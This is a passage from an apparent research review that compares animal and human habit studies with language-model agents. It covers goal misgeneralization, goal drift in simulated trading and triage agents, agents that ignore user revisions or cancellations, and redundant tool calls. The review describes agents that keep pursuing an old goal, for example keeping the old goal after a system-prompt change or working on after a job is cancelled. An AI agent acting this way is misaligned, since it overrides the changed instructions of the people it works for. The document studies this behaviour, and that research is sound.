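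The researchers instead measured how far the routes overlapped, dividing the number of squares common to both routes by the number in either. The average was 65.6 per cent, which they took as a sign that the key changed the model's behaviour. But a model that chooses partly at random between two equal paths will often take different routes through the same grid. It would be fairer to compare this figure with the overlap between two runs without a key.

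These experiments are only an analogue of contingency degradation. As in CogEval, the model had no training in the task, so its detours can't be a habit formed there. It read in the prompt what keys and doors do, and it could see from the start of a run whether there was a door.

The researchers suspect that the model goes after useless keys because of associations it acquired in training, since collecting keys usually means progress in games. The task in the prompt may not always override such an association. Replacing the key with an object that has no such history, such as a blue stone that opens a wall, could test this. If the model ignored a useless stone but still went after a useless key, the result would support their explanation.

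The model may also have misread some grids, so a detour towards a key could be an ordinary navigation error. In grids without keys, the researchers used probes to reconstruct a map from the model's internal activity. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right on the reconstructed map. The maps were rough, and the researchers did not report this analysis for the grids with keys.

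### Keys and chests

In an earlier experiment, agents learned what keys were for from the task itself. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in mazes where opening a chest earned a reward and used up one key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key could lead to another reward. The test reversed the ratio, so with six keys and three chests, for example, the fourth key was worthless.

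The agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, which only delayed their reward. Sometimes an agent spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which showed the keys it had already collected. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agents had learned to gather keys and sometimes visit chests, a simpler objective that worked well while keys were scarce.

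*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which rebuilt the task, explains why training could not rule out that the agent values keys for their own sake. With 3 keys and 10 chests, such an agent behaves almost like one that values only chests, but with 10 keys and 3 chests it makes long detours for keys it can't use.

In *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), agents collected apples and could pick up shields against monsters. A collision destroyed both the shield and the monster, so shields were useless once the monsters were gone. In 200-step episodes, agents trained on 25-step episodes collected more shields and fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step episodes. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had encountered situations without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step episodes.

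In both studies, the agents received no further training before the test. A rat in a free-outcome experiment has days to discover that pressing has become pointless, but these agents had to recognize a useless key or shield without ever having learned from one. The results show what the agents had learned in training, but not how further training with the link broken would affect their behavior.

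### Judging contingency from a written record

A language model could fail a contingency test because it doesn't work out that the contingency is zero. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, tested this by asking models to judge the evidence without acting on it. Each of 1,000 scenarios listed 20 to 100 patients and stated whether each had taken a medicine and whether they had recovered. Recovery was equally common with and without the medicine. The models rated the medicine's effectiveness from 0 (ineffective) through 50 (quite effective) to 100 (totally effective).

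| Model | Mean rating | Share of ratings at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Mini | 75.7 | 0% |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 40.5 | 4.6% |
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 33.1 | 20.5% |

Invented names such as "Glimber medicine" did not lower the ratings, so knowledge of real medicines can't be the main explanation. Carro and colleagues conclude that the models are prone to inferring causes where there are none. But they tested the models only on cases with zero contingency. A model that rates a useless medicine at 40 might rate an effective one at 90, which would mean it is sensitive to contingency but uses the scale badly. The researchers note that models may avoid extreme answers, and that they did not ask the models for step-by-step reasoning. All three models are now old.

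Human versions of the task can be passive, as here, or active, with the participant deciding whether to give the medicine. *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (2026) used an active task in which six models, including GPT-5, experimented with objects to find out which ones produced an effect and by what rule. This tests whether a model can discover a cause, which it would need to do before it could notice that its own action no longer produced the result.

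### Tool calls that achieve nothing

Agents built on language models act by calling tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs commands. A call is unnecessary if the model could have answered without it, much as a lever press is unnecessary when pellets arrive anyway. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports that agents often make unnecessary calls. It also reports that a probe could predict whether a task needed a tool, and that using these predictions cut unnecessary calls while preserving accuracy on hard tasks. The models seem to have had the relevant information but not used it when deciding whether to call a tool.

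Repeating a tool call that has already achieved nothing is closer to pressing a lever in extinction. *CARE-PO* (2026), which presents a method for making agents' tool calls more efficient, cites research in which software engineering agents repeated the same search without acting on its result. On long tasks, agents can get stuck in this loop for the rest of the run. The paper distinguishes repeated calls from calls that return nothing new. Its method reduced the number of calls a 9-billion-parameter model made, and the largest share of that reduction came from repeated calls.

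Trying again is sensible if a tool sometimes fails at random, even though it looks like persistence. Some tools are themselves language-model agents, as in *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026), and might give a different answer the second time. A proper test would first let the agent learn that a call works, then disable the tool permanently and let the agent experience enough failures to tell a broken tool from an unreliable one. The experimenter could then compare this agent's calls with those of an agent whose tool still works.

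The agent must also be able to see that its action has no effect. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) points out that common benchmarks assume a tool's response accurately reflects what happened. In real use, the response may be missing, late or wrong. An agent that receives a success message after every call has no reason to stop calling the tool.

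Sometimes the software between the model and the tool breaks the link between an action and its result. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, examined 47,828 commands from real sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Its command tool altered 12 per cent of the calls that contained code, escape sequences or long text. When it changed the backslashes in a call, the wrong action ran without a reported error 80.7 per cent of the time. An agent may then keep repeating a correct command that never reaches its target intact.

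Yang and colleagues found that a method using only the session record attributed 95.1 per cent of failures to the model, although the software had caused more than half of them. Before treating repeated calls as persistence, an experimenter should therefore compare the command the model wrote with the command that ran.

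## Cancelling or changing the end goal of a language-model agent

The most direct way to test whether a subgoal depends on its end goal would be to cancel the end goal while the agent is working on the subgoal, then count the agent's further steps towards the subgoal. In the earlier example, an agent seeks administrator access to cut the cost of a web service. The agent would receive a message that the company has shut the service down, but no instruction to stop, and the tester would count how many more times it asks for access.

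A control agent, at the same point in the same job, would learn that the company has shut down a different service. If the control agent makes an average of eight requests after the message and the first agent makes two, the cancellation reduced requests by three-quarters. The control also identifies an agent that stops working whenever a message arrives, which would otherwise pass the test without responding to the message's content.

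Both agents need an accepted way to end the job. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) tested coding agents on repair tasks they couldn't complete, for instance because the source files were read-only. When the task needed outside help, 98.6 per cent of runs collected enough evidence to show this, yet 33.5 per cent carried on until their budget ran out. Giving the agents a tool for handing the problem to a human cut the share of runs that used up their budget from 34.0 to 6.7 per cent. Without such a tool, an agent might keep working after a cancellation just because it has no indication that it may leave a job unfinished.

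No one seems to have published a full cancellation test of this kind. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, came closest by asking agents to stop partway through a task and counting the commands they ran afterwards, but this tests only whether an agent obeys a request to stop. The results differed greatly between models.

### A temporary goal that outlasts its purpose

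Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, studied agents that had to drop a subgoal once it had served its purpose. Each agent managed a fund in a simulated stock market that advanced in quarterly steps. Its system prompt set a lasting goal of minimizing carbon emissions, but instructed it to pursue profit first as a means to that goal. When the fund reached a certain size, such as $5 billion, the agent had to switch to low-emission stocks and sell the high-emission ones. The fund reached this size after a fixed number of steps whatever the agent did, but the agent had to check the figure with a tool and notice that the profit phase was over.

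By then, more than 95 per cent of the agent's portfolio was in the profitable, high-emission stocks. The researchers followed its choices for ten more steps and compared them with those of a baseline agent that had pursued low emissions from the start. They calculated two scores:

drift through action = baseline agent's share of budget put into low-emission stocks − tested agent's share

drift through inaction = tested agent's final share of holdings in high-emission stocks − baseline agent's share

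Negative results count as 0. If the baseline agent invests 80 per cent of its budget in low-emission stocks and the tested agent invests 60 per cent, the drift through action is 0.2.

Drift increased with the length of the profit phase in all four models tested, but by very different amounts. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went back to low-emission stocks even after 64 steps (more than 90,000 tokens). Its score for drift through action was 0 in all 240 runs, including those where messages from stakeholders and news articles pushed it towards profit. Claude 3.5 Haiku invested its new money correctly, but the longer the profit phase lasted, the more of its old stocks it failed to sell. Drift through inaction was consistently greater than drift through action.

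At the end of the runs that included pressure towards profit, the researchers also asked each agent to state its goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never named a goal that conflicted with the system prompt, while GPT-4o mini did so in a large majority of runs. This could mean that profit had replaced low emissions as GPT-4o mini's end goal, or, because the question came after the trading, that the model inferred its goal from the record of its purchases.

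To find out why the agents drifted, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with one long message that repeated a single token. Most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the system prompt explains little of it. They then restored the user's messages but replaced the agent's side of the profit phase with random strings. Drift increased with the number of these turns, which suggests that the models were partly continuing patterns in their context. The models that drifted most in the original experiment also tended to drift most here, but few of the correlations were statistically significant.

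This resembles the repetition account of habit, except that the repetition happens in the model's context rather than in training, and the model can pick up a pattern from actions it never took. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued from a profit phase that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had carried out than when it continued from its own. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed some drift through action for the first time when it continued from GPT-4o mini's profit phase. Most of these differences were not significant either.

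The experiment has two limitations as a cancellation test. The end goal stayed in force throughout, and further profit became pointless because the agent had already made enough. The system prompt also told the agent what to do next, including which stocks to sell. An agent that kept its high-emission stocks may have come to value profit for its own sake, but it may also have missed the threshold or forgotten a delayed instruction.

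### Newer models in trading and triage

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment in March 2026 with newer models and the two goals swapped, so that low emissions came first and profit was the lasting goal. They scored each step separately, which lets an agent recover from an early mistake:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in the right stocks − money in the wrong stocks) ÷ total budget

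An agent with all its money in the right stocks scores 0, and one with all its money in the wrong stocks scores 1.

The newer models consistently recognized that the first phase had ended. After 16 steps of pursuing low emissions, most had drift scores close to 0. After 32 steps, Qwen3-235B and both versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 drifted noticeably, though they could identify the correct goal.

In a harder version, GPT-4o mini carried out the first phase and the next ten steps, and a newer model then took over for another ten. Most models invested new money correctly but failed to sell the environmental stocks they had inherited. The table gives the results after a 32-step first phase and the results of a third experiment, in which the researchers changed the end goal itself.

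| Model | After its own first phase | After taking over from GPT-4o mini | After the end goal changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Low drift | Consistently reached 0 | Adopted the new goal |
| GPT-5-mini | Low drift | Did not consistently reach 0 | Adopted the new goal |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | Low drift | Did not consistently reach 0 | Adopted the new goal |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Low drift | Did not consistently reach 0 | Adopted the new goal |
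| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | Higher drift | Did not consistently reach 0 | Mostly adopted the new goal |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Higher drift | Did not consistently reach 0 | Kept the old goal |
| Qwen3-235B | Higher drift | Did not consistently reach 0 | Kept the old goal |

The last column comes nearest to withdrawing an end goal. After an agent had pursued profit for 15 steps, the researchers changed the goal in its system prompt to low emissions, without sending a message about the change. The agent's context then contained an instruction to reduce emissions followed by 15 steps of its own profit-seeking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B may have kept pursuing profit because they did not detect the edit, or because they gave more weight to the record than to the prompt. The simulated stakeholders were also now pressing for profit. Reasoning seems to have helped Claude Sonnet 4.5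 a good deal, though it made less difference after the 32-step first phase.

Menon and colleagues also had agents order the queue in a hospital emergency room, where the lasting goal was to put insured patients first. They measured drift as the number of patient pairs in the wrong order divided by the maximum possible. With two insured and two uninsured patients, four pairs can be in the wrong order, so a queue with one such pair scores 0.25. After a 30-step temporary goal, all the models identified the lasting goal and most followed it well. GPT-5-mini and both versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash drifted more than they had in trading. But when models took over from GPT-4o mini, only Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning did not recover completely.

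The researchers suspect that sorting a queue is easier than managing a portfolio. They also suggest that the models' own values may have affected the results. A model reluctant to put insured patients ahead of sicker ones could appear stuck on its earlier goal. With only five runs per condition, the triage results are mainly a reason not to generalize from the trading game.

### Users who change their request

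Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, introduced InterruptBench, which tests agents on 165 tasks on websites such as an online shop and a map service. They first let an agent work on an initial request. They then replayed the first 60 per cent of its actions, inserted a message from the user, and let the agent continue. The message added a missing detail, corrected a mistake, or retracted a condition.

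For each number of actions after the message, the researchers calculated the share of tasks that the agent had completed. These curves rose steeply over about the first ten actions and then flattened. For example, when the message added a detail, Claude Opus 4.5 had completed about 50 per cent of tasks after ten actions and 55 per cent after thirty. The researchers compared each curve with a baseline in which the agent never received the message but still had to satisfy the final request. The table lists the final success rate for the baseline first and the interrupted run second, both calculated from the paper's counts of successful tasks.

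| Model | Detail added | Mistake corrected | Condition retracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13% → 55% | 2% → 54% | 30% → 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% → 44% | 4% → 41% | 26% → 39% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8% → 38% | 5% → 37% | 18% → 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12% → 30% | 2% → 26% | 16% → 30% |
| Qwen3 | 8% → 27% | 1% → 26% | 20% → 28% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 8% → 22% | 2% → 18% | 13% → 19% |

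The corrections are the best evidence that agents acted on what they were told, since agents almost never succeeded without being told. Retractions made less difference to success and mainly helped agents finish sooner.

These retractions always leave the end goal in place. To create them, the researchers added an unnecessary condition to the initial request in an ordinary task and had the user withdraw it later. For example, a user might ask for the cheapest red kettle with free delivery and then say that delivery doesn't matter, but the agent still has to find a red kettle. In every task the correct response is to carry on, so an agent that stopped would fail.

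The success rates also don't measure how much work an agent put into meeting the withdrawn condition. An agent that ignores a retraction can succeed, presumably because a result that meets the stricter request sometimes meets the looser one too. Difficult websites can also cause an agent to fail even when it takes the retraction into account.

An agent can notice a change and still fail. In one failed run, the user asked for a comparison of walking and driving times, then added a new starting point after the agent had requested a route. The agent left the old starting point in the form and reported times for the wrong journey. A tester who only asked the agent where the journey started might have concluded that it had adapted.

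Claude Opus 4.5 didn't seem to do worse when it had completed more of the old task. It succeeded on 47 per cent of tasks when the message came a fifth of the way through and 57 per cent when it came four-fifths of the way through. Zou and colleagues report that weaker models did worse with later messages. But their figures for Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 are identical at three of the four interruption points, so at least one set probably contains a copying error.

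### Revising a plan that is already under way

InterruptBench doesn't include a comparison with agents that knew the final request from the start, so it can't show how much of the difficulty comes from the change itself. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) included this comparison in StreamBench, where agents used simulated tools to plan an event, arrange a trip or publish a report. As soon as an agent took its first step that it couldn't fully undo, such as sending a proposal, the user revised the request in a way that contradicted that step. In one of the five types of revision, the user cancelled a requirement.

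The researchers compared several ways of handling the revision. A language model rated the final result from 1 to 5, checking what the agent had actually sent, booked and paid for. These are the results with DeepSeek-V3:

| Response to the revision | Quality, all revisions | Quality, cancelled requirement | Earlier steps discarded, all revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent knew the final request from the start | 3.79 | 4.94 | 0 |
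| Undo everything and restart | 3.17 | 3.46 | 11.4 |
| Undo from the first conflicting step | 3.07 | 2.94 | 0.8 |
| Add the revision to the request and continue | 2.78 | 2.80 | 0 |
| Ignore the revision | 1.99 | 2.06 | 0 |

When a requirement was cancelled partway through, agents that simply read about the cancellation and continued scored 2.80, while agents that knew about it from the start did almost perfectly. This gap of 2.14 points was the largest for any type of revision. In Zhai and colleagues' figures, cancellation was the easiest type only for agents that knew from the start or restarted, although the paper calls it the easiest for every method.

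StreamBench still falls short of the ideal test because the rest of the job continues after a requirement is cancelled. Its quality score also combines different failures. An agent can lose points for continuing to work on the cancelled requirement, leaving an outdated email uncorrected, or damaging another part of the plan.

Restarting isn't a good general solution, since much of the old work may still be useful. *Commitment Hierarchies under Intent Revision* (2026) reports that after a typical revision on one benchmark, 43 per cent of the work in a restart would go to reproducing results that were still valid. *Async-RBench* (2026) raises the same problem for agents that delegate work to other agents. If a late report invalidates part of the work, the main agent has to redo that part without rebuilding the rest. An agent may therefore be right to continue with a subgoal after a revision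 if the subgoal also serves the new request.

### Removing one requirement from the instruction

In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (November 2026), Liu, Zhu and colleagues measured how removing part of a goal changed a model's next action. They used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as putting a heated mug on a side table. Models often failed this kind of task by putting the mug down before heating it. The researchers collected 116 situations in which the agent was at the destination with an object that it still had to heat, cool or clean. The agent could put the object down in one action, but it had to go elsewhere to do the required step.

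Six models received each situation twice, once with the full instruction and once with the placement removed, so that "put a heated mug on the side table" became "heat a mug". The history, available actions and remaining budget were the same in both versions. Three were decision models, which assign a probability to each option instead of writing text. The other three were general language models that answered the same questions without reasoning first.

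The result for JEV, a decision model from the company TypeSafe AI, was:

| Type of action | Full instruction | Placement removed |
|---|---|---|
| Put the object down | 63.8% | 2.5% |
| Work towards heating, cooling or cleaning it | 14.6% | 77.6% |
| Anything else | 21.6% | 19.9% |

All six models shifted in the same direction. They could evidently identify the required step, but the easier requirement distracted them from it. Adding a hint to consider dependencies between requirements changed success rates by only −2.8 to +5.2 percentage points.

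This is good evidence that the tendency to put the object down depended on the instruction. If the models had a fixed response to holding a mug beside a table, removing the placement would have made little difference. Measuring probabilities can also reveal a weak tendency that would rarely show up in a count of actions.

However, the models were not told that the task had changed. Each was given the shorter instruction from the start, much as the agent in the key-and-door experiments could observe from the start that there was no door. Placement was also a requirement of the task itself, not just a means to something else. To get closer to a cancellation test, the researchers could choose situations in which an agent is about to open the microwave, announce that the user now wants a task that needs no heating, and measure the probability the agent still assigns to opening it.

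### Pointless persistence and orderly finishing

An agent may have good reason to keep working after its task is cancelled, so counting its further steps can make a careful agent look as if it is still pursuing the cancelled goal. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes agents that had to rebook a flight, cancelled the original booking first, and then found no suitable replacement, leaving the user with no flight. If the user withdrew the request just after the agent cancelled the original booking, stopping at once would also leave the user without a flight, so the agent should first try to get the booking back.

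Zhai and colleagues divide actions into four classes by whether an agent can undo them, which helps to distinguish an agent that is cleaning up after a cancelled goal from one that is still pursuing it. The table shows these classes for an agent that was planning a party when the host cancelled it.

| What the agent had already done | Reasonable next step | Pointless persistence |
|---|---|---|
| Searched for venues (changes nothing) | None | Searching for more venues |
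| Drafted a guest list (can be undone) | Save or delete the draft | Adding more guests |
| Booked a venue (can be offset, perhaps for a fee) | Cancel the booking | Ordering food for the venue |
| Made a payment that is final (can't be undone) | Report the payment | Making the next payment |

An agent's behavior after a cancellation is harder to classify when its work is half finished. For example, the owner might cancel a job while the agent is rewriting a configuration file, leaving a file that the service can't run with. The agent could restore the old version or finish the new one, but finishing it involves the same steps as continuing the cancelled job. A tester could give the half-written file to a second agent that never had the original job and ask it only to get the service running. If the second agent needs three steps and the first takes twelve, cleanup doesn't explain the first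 agent's nine extra steps.

An agent might also finish a subgoal because the subgoal is nearly complete. This makes sense if the result has another use, but models can stay with a goal for too long when a better one is available. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* includes a game, originally designed to study the sunk cost fallacy, in which players try to fill as many nets as possible. People tend to stick with their current net after another has become the better choice. GPT-5 did this even more than people and filled fewer nets on average, although it was as good as people at choosing the best option once it switched.

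Testers can avoid most of these difficulties by choosing a subgoal with no other use and cancelling the end goal between steps, when no file is half-written and no booking half-made. Further steps towards the subgoal would then be hard to justify as finishing up, though the agent might still have misunderstood an ambiguous cancellation message.

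## Whether longer training makes agents insensitive

An agent may pass a devaluation or cancellation test early in training and fail it later. Psychologists have long thought that rats change in this way. According to Keramati and colleagues, Adams discovered in 1982 that moderately trained rats respond to devaluation but overtrained rats don't, and a long series of experiments replicated the result. If trained networks change in the same way, a developer who tests an agent halfway through training could be badly wrong about the finished agent.

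### Overtraining in rats and mice

*Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* reports a recent version of the experiment, in which 27 mice learned to press a lever for a flavoured drink that became available at irregular intervals averaging 30 seconds. One group trained on this schedule for an hour a day for two days, and the other for seven days. The researchers then tested each mouse in extinction after 45 minutes of free access to the flavour it had worked for or to another one. The mice with two days of training pressed much less after drinking the flavour they had worked for. The mice with seven days pressed about as much after either flavour (p = 0.63).

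When the researchers inhibited the dorsolateral striatum of overtrained mice, the mice became sensitive again to both devaluation and omission. This suggests that the longer training had overridden what the mice knew about the drink without erasing it.

The amount of training alone predicts insensitivity poorly. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* (2022), 44 rats with at least 100 training sessions still pressed less for alcohol after drinking it freely. The type of schedule may explain why they differed from the mice. The rats earned alcohol after an average of three presses, so faster pressing brought more of it, whereas the mice gained little by pressing faster. Bouton notes that habits develop more quickly on schedules like the one for the mice.

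Sensitivity to devaluation doesn't always change in one direction as training continues. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, rats were sensitive to devaluation after 8 days of training but not after 2 or 16. Long practice can't explain the insensitivity after 2 days. An experimenter who compared only days 2 and 8 would have concluded that training makes rats more sensitive to devaluation.

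Bouton's laboratory also found that the predictability of the pellets affects whether a habit forms. Rats could earn pellets only during a 30-second tone, and about half of the tones ended without a pellet. These rats were still sensitive to devaluation after 66 sessions, in which they had earned about 1,054 pellets by pressing. Rats trained without the tone had formed a habit after earning about 360.

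A later experiment used shorter tones and compared rats that earned food during every tone with rats that earned it during only half. Both groups had the same number of rewarded tones, so the second group heard twice as many tones. Only the rats rewarded during every tone formed a habit. Bouton suggests that animals stop attending to an action once its reward is fully predictable. However, when lever insertion replaced the tone as the signal, both kinds of training produced habits.

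### Habits that switch back

Bouton also describes several ways to make an overtrained rat goal-directed again. In one experiment, rats with extended training had a single session in which the lever delivered sucrose instead of the usual grain pellets, or the reverse. The experimenters then devalued the original food. Rats that had the switch pressed less, while rats without it kept pressing.

The surprise didn't have to involve the lever. In another experiment, the experimenters gave rats an unexpected meal of a different pellet in their home cages just before the test, and this had the same effect. (The overtrained mice also ate before their test and stayed insensitive, so a meal doesn't always do this.)

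Moving a rat to a different chamber can also make it sensitive to devaluation again. Rats learned to press in one chamber and then practised in a second until pressing became a habit. They were insensitive to devaluation in the second chamber, but sensitive in the first and in a third where they had never pressed.

These results are evidence against insensitivity being a lasting property of the animal. If an artificial agent's habits depend on its surroundings as a rat's do, the agent could pass a test in a special environment and fail the same test in the environment where it was trained.

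### Failures to produce the effect in people

Until 2018, only one experiment had shown the overtraining effect in people. Tricomi and colleagues (2009) had 31 participants press keys for two snacks on either one day or three, then eat one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. The three-day group's key presses were less sensitive to that snack's loss of value.

*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts, made between 2011 and 2016, to make people insensitive to outcome devaluation by training them for longer. In the first experiment, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid unpleasant shocks to either wrist. Some practised with each warning signal twice and others 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist. Pressing for that wrist fell by an average of 74 percentage points, compared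 with 2 for the other, and the amount of practice made no significant difference to the gap.

In the second experiment, which used loud noise instead of shocks, 72 people practised each signal for 4, 48 or 96 trials. The group with 48 trials differed significantly from the group with 4, but the group with 96 did not. If practice were producing habits, the group that practised most should have shown the strongest effect.

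In the third experiment, 43 people learned to press keys for pictures of coins, practising some responses 160 times and others 32 times. A supposed stock market crash then made some of the coins costly to collect. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports no evidence that the extra practice made people less sensitive to the change. The last two experiments repeated Tricomi and colleagues' design and also found no effect of longer training.

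Two later replications, one by Pool and colleagues at several sites and one by Gera and colleagues, also found no difference between one and three days of training. But most participants in both training groups kept pressing for the devalued snack. The researchers concluded that the task created habits so readily that one day of training was enough.

Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, propose that people who persist may still value the outcome. A person who is full may want to take the snack home, or may not be as full as the experimenter thinks. Their version of the task used money, and they devalued one of the outcomes by making it cost the participant money. Among 107 people, the amount of training again had no effect, but this time most participants adjusted their behaviour. Those who did not were more likely to have misunderstood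 the instructions. The researchers also reanalysed the data from the two earlier studies and found more persistence where the devaluation had worked less well.

This seems a better explanation than habits forming fully within a day. Three days of practice could still have had an effect that went undetected, because the threat of losing money gives people a strong reason to override any habit they have.

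*Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) found such a trace in response times. Participants switched between two sets of learned responses, one of which they had practised more. When they answered in about half a second to a second, overtrained participants favoured the better-practised set more strongly than moderately trained participants did. By 2.5 to 3 seconds, this difference had largely disappeared. Longer practice had apparently built a tendency that people could suppress if they had time. In Watson and colleagues' experiments, repetition likewise made responses feel more automatic without making people less sensitive to a change in outcomes.

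A contingency test may be no better at revealing such a tendency. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (2025) found no sign of habit after three days of practice, although its authors think habits had probably formed. Laboratory practice may also be too brief and too concentrated to form habits. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) notes that everyday habits take weeks or months to form, and that practice spread over time favours them.

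### Why theories expect the effect

The main accounts of habit give training length different roles. In one account, experience makes cached values more certain, so they gain control of behavior. In another, repetition strengthens a value-free habit. Under the repetition rule given earlier, with a learning rate of 0.01, a habit's strength rises from 0 to 0.63 after 100 presses and to 0.99 after 500.

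The results of the tone experiments are hard to explain by repetition alone. The rats that earned food in only half of the tones had twice as many occasions to press, yet they formed no habit. This might be because less predictable rewards leave cached values less certain, but Bouton doubts that existing reinforcement learning theories can explain the result.

*Active inference and learning* (Friston, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2016) proposes that an agent learns habits by observing its own goal-directed behaviour. The agent counts which states have followed which, and treats "do what I usually do here" as one more policy alongside its plans. This policy works well only if the current state determines the best action. If the best action also depends on something that changes, such as the current goal, the habit will often be wrong, however many times the agent has acted.

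### An agent with a default policy

Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, built an artificial agent that shows an overtraining effect. It has two recurrent networks of the same size, which receive the same inputs. The control network chooses every action and learns by an actor-critic method. The default network learns to imitate the control network, but noise in its connections limits how much detail it can store. It therefore picks up the control network's most frequent behaviour. Together, the networks maximize:

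expected reward − α × (divergence of control from default) − β × (complexity of default)

The divergence measures how far the control network's action probabilities are from the default network's. The idea comes from the minimum description length principle, which favours the shortest total description of some data, in this case the agent's own behaviour. A simple default plus a few exceptions gives a shorter description than a long list of what to do in each situation.

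In the overtraining experiment, the agent chose between pressing a lever and "leisure". It had between 100 and 2,000 training trials, followed by 750 trials with changed payoffs. Moskovitz and colleagues then measured how often it still pressed the lever. The table gives the average payoff of each choice, and its last row shows a condition they did not run.

| Condition | Pressing | Leisure | Advantage of pressing |
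|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| "Contingency degradation" | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Omission | 0 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| Free outcomes | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 |

Moskovitz and colleagues describe contingency degradation as delivering rewards whether or not the agent acts. But in their simulation, pressing the lever stopped yielding rewards and leisure yielded only what it had before, so the condition was really extinction. If rewards had been delivered regardless of action, pressing would still have been rewarded half the time, and leisure would have yielded an extra reward of 1 equally often. Leisure would have been better by the same 0.1 on average, but this difference would have been harder to detect because the rewards would have varied much more, so the agent might well have kept pressing for longer.

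The longer the agent had trained, the more it was still pressing at the end of the 750 trials. The objective helps to explain why. If the default network stays fixed, the best policy for the control network is:

odds of pressing = default's odds of pressing × exp(advantage of pressing ÷ α)

Moskovitz and colleagues set α to 0.1. Suppose long training has left the default network pressing 99 per cent of the time, or at odds of 99 to 1. In the extinction condition, the formula multiplies these odds by exp(−1), or about 0.37, so the best policy still presses 97 per cent of the time. If the default had no preference, the best policy would press only 27 per cent of the time. Under omission, the lost reward outweighs even this strong default, and the best policy presses 20 per cent of the time.

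An agent of this kind can therefore keep pressing even when its control network has correctly learned that the lever pays nothing, because departing from the default costs more than leisure gains. The default does gradually follow the control network. Each time it catches up, the odds fall by the same factor again, so it takes about five rounds to go from 99 per cent to an even chance. In training, one such round multiplies the odds by about 55. (This calculation leaves out the complexity penalty and the noise in learning.)

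Removing the default network weakened the effect of long training, much as inhibiting the dorsolateral striatum did in the mice, but didn't eliminate it. One likely reason is that the control network learns by policy gradient, and a nearly deterministic policy rarely tries the alternative.

The comparison with the mice is limited because the agent kept learning throughout the 750 trials. The experiment therefore shows that long training slows relearning, but not whether the agent would respond to a devalued outcome before relearning. With frozen weights and no information about the change, the agent would keep pressing no matter how long it had trained.

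### A habit in an agent that still follows its goal

Another simulation by Moskovitz and colleagues shows that extensive training does not necessarily make the whole agent insensitive. The agent learned to move through four rooms to one of two places, specified by a goal input. One place was the goal in 90 per cent of episodes and the other in 10 per cent. After 30,000 episodes, the agent still went to the rarer goal when the input specified it.

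The default network had nevertheless learned to ignore the goal input. When the researchers removed the control network, the agent always went to the more common goal. Long training had created a habit that a test of the intact agent would have missed, because the control network overrode it. People apparently also override habits when they have a few seconds to respond.

The same default can also help. In a related task, the agent trained for 40,000 episodes on half of the possible goal locations and then had to reach the other half. It found a shortest path to a new goal sooner than an agent without the complexity penalty. Moskovitz and colleagues warn that after only a few tasks, a default network can fit their solutions too closely and then bias the agent toward the wrong actions on a new task, though the complexity penalty reduces this problem. They regard the persistence after long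 lever training as a downside of a bias that usually helps.

### Amount of training and variety of goals

The lever and navigation tasks differ in many ways, but one difference is that the goal varied only in the second. A small example shows why this could matter more than the number of trials. Suppose a network decides whether to press a lever by calculating:

score for pressing = a × goal input + b

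A score of 0 gives a 50 per cent chance of pressing, 2 gives 88 per cent and 4 gives 98 per cent. If the goal input is 1 in every training trial, the network's behaviour depends only on the sum of a and b. Each update changes both by the same amount, so if both start at 0, both are 2 when the score reaches 4. If the experimenter then changes the goal input to 0, the score falls only to 2, and the network still presses 88 per cent of the time.

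If we train the same network until its score is 8, both numbers are 4, and the network presses 98 per cent of the time without the goal. Longer training has made it less sensitive, although it still chooses in the same way and no second system has taken over.

The result reverses if the goal input is 0 in half of the training trials and pressing wastes effort in those trials. These trials lower b and leave a unchanged. Training might then reach a = 8 and b = −4, which gives a 98 per cent chance of pressing with the goal and 2 per cent without it. Further training widens this gap.

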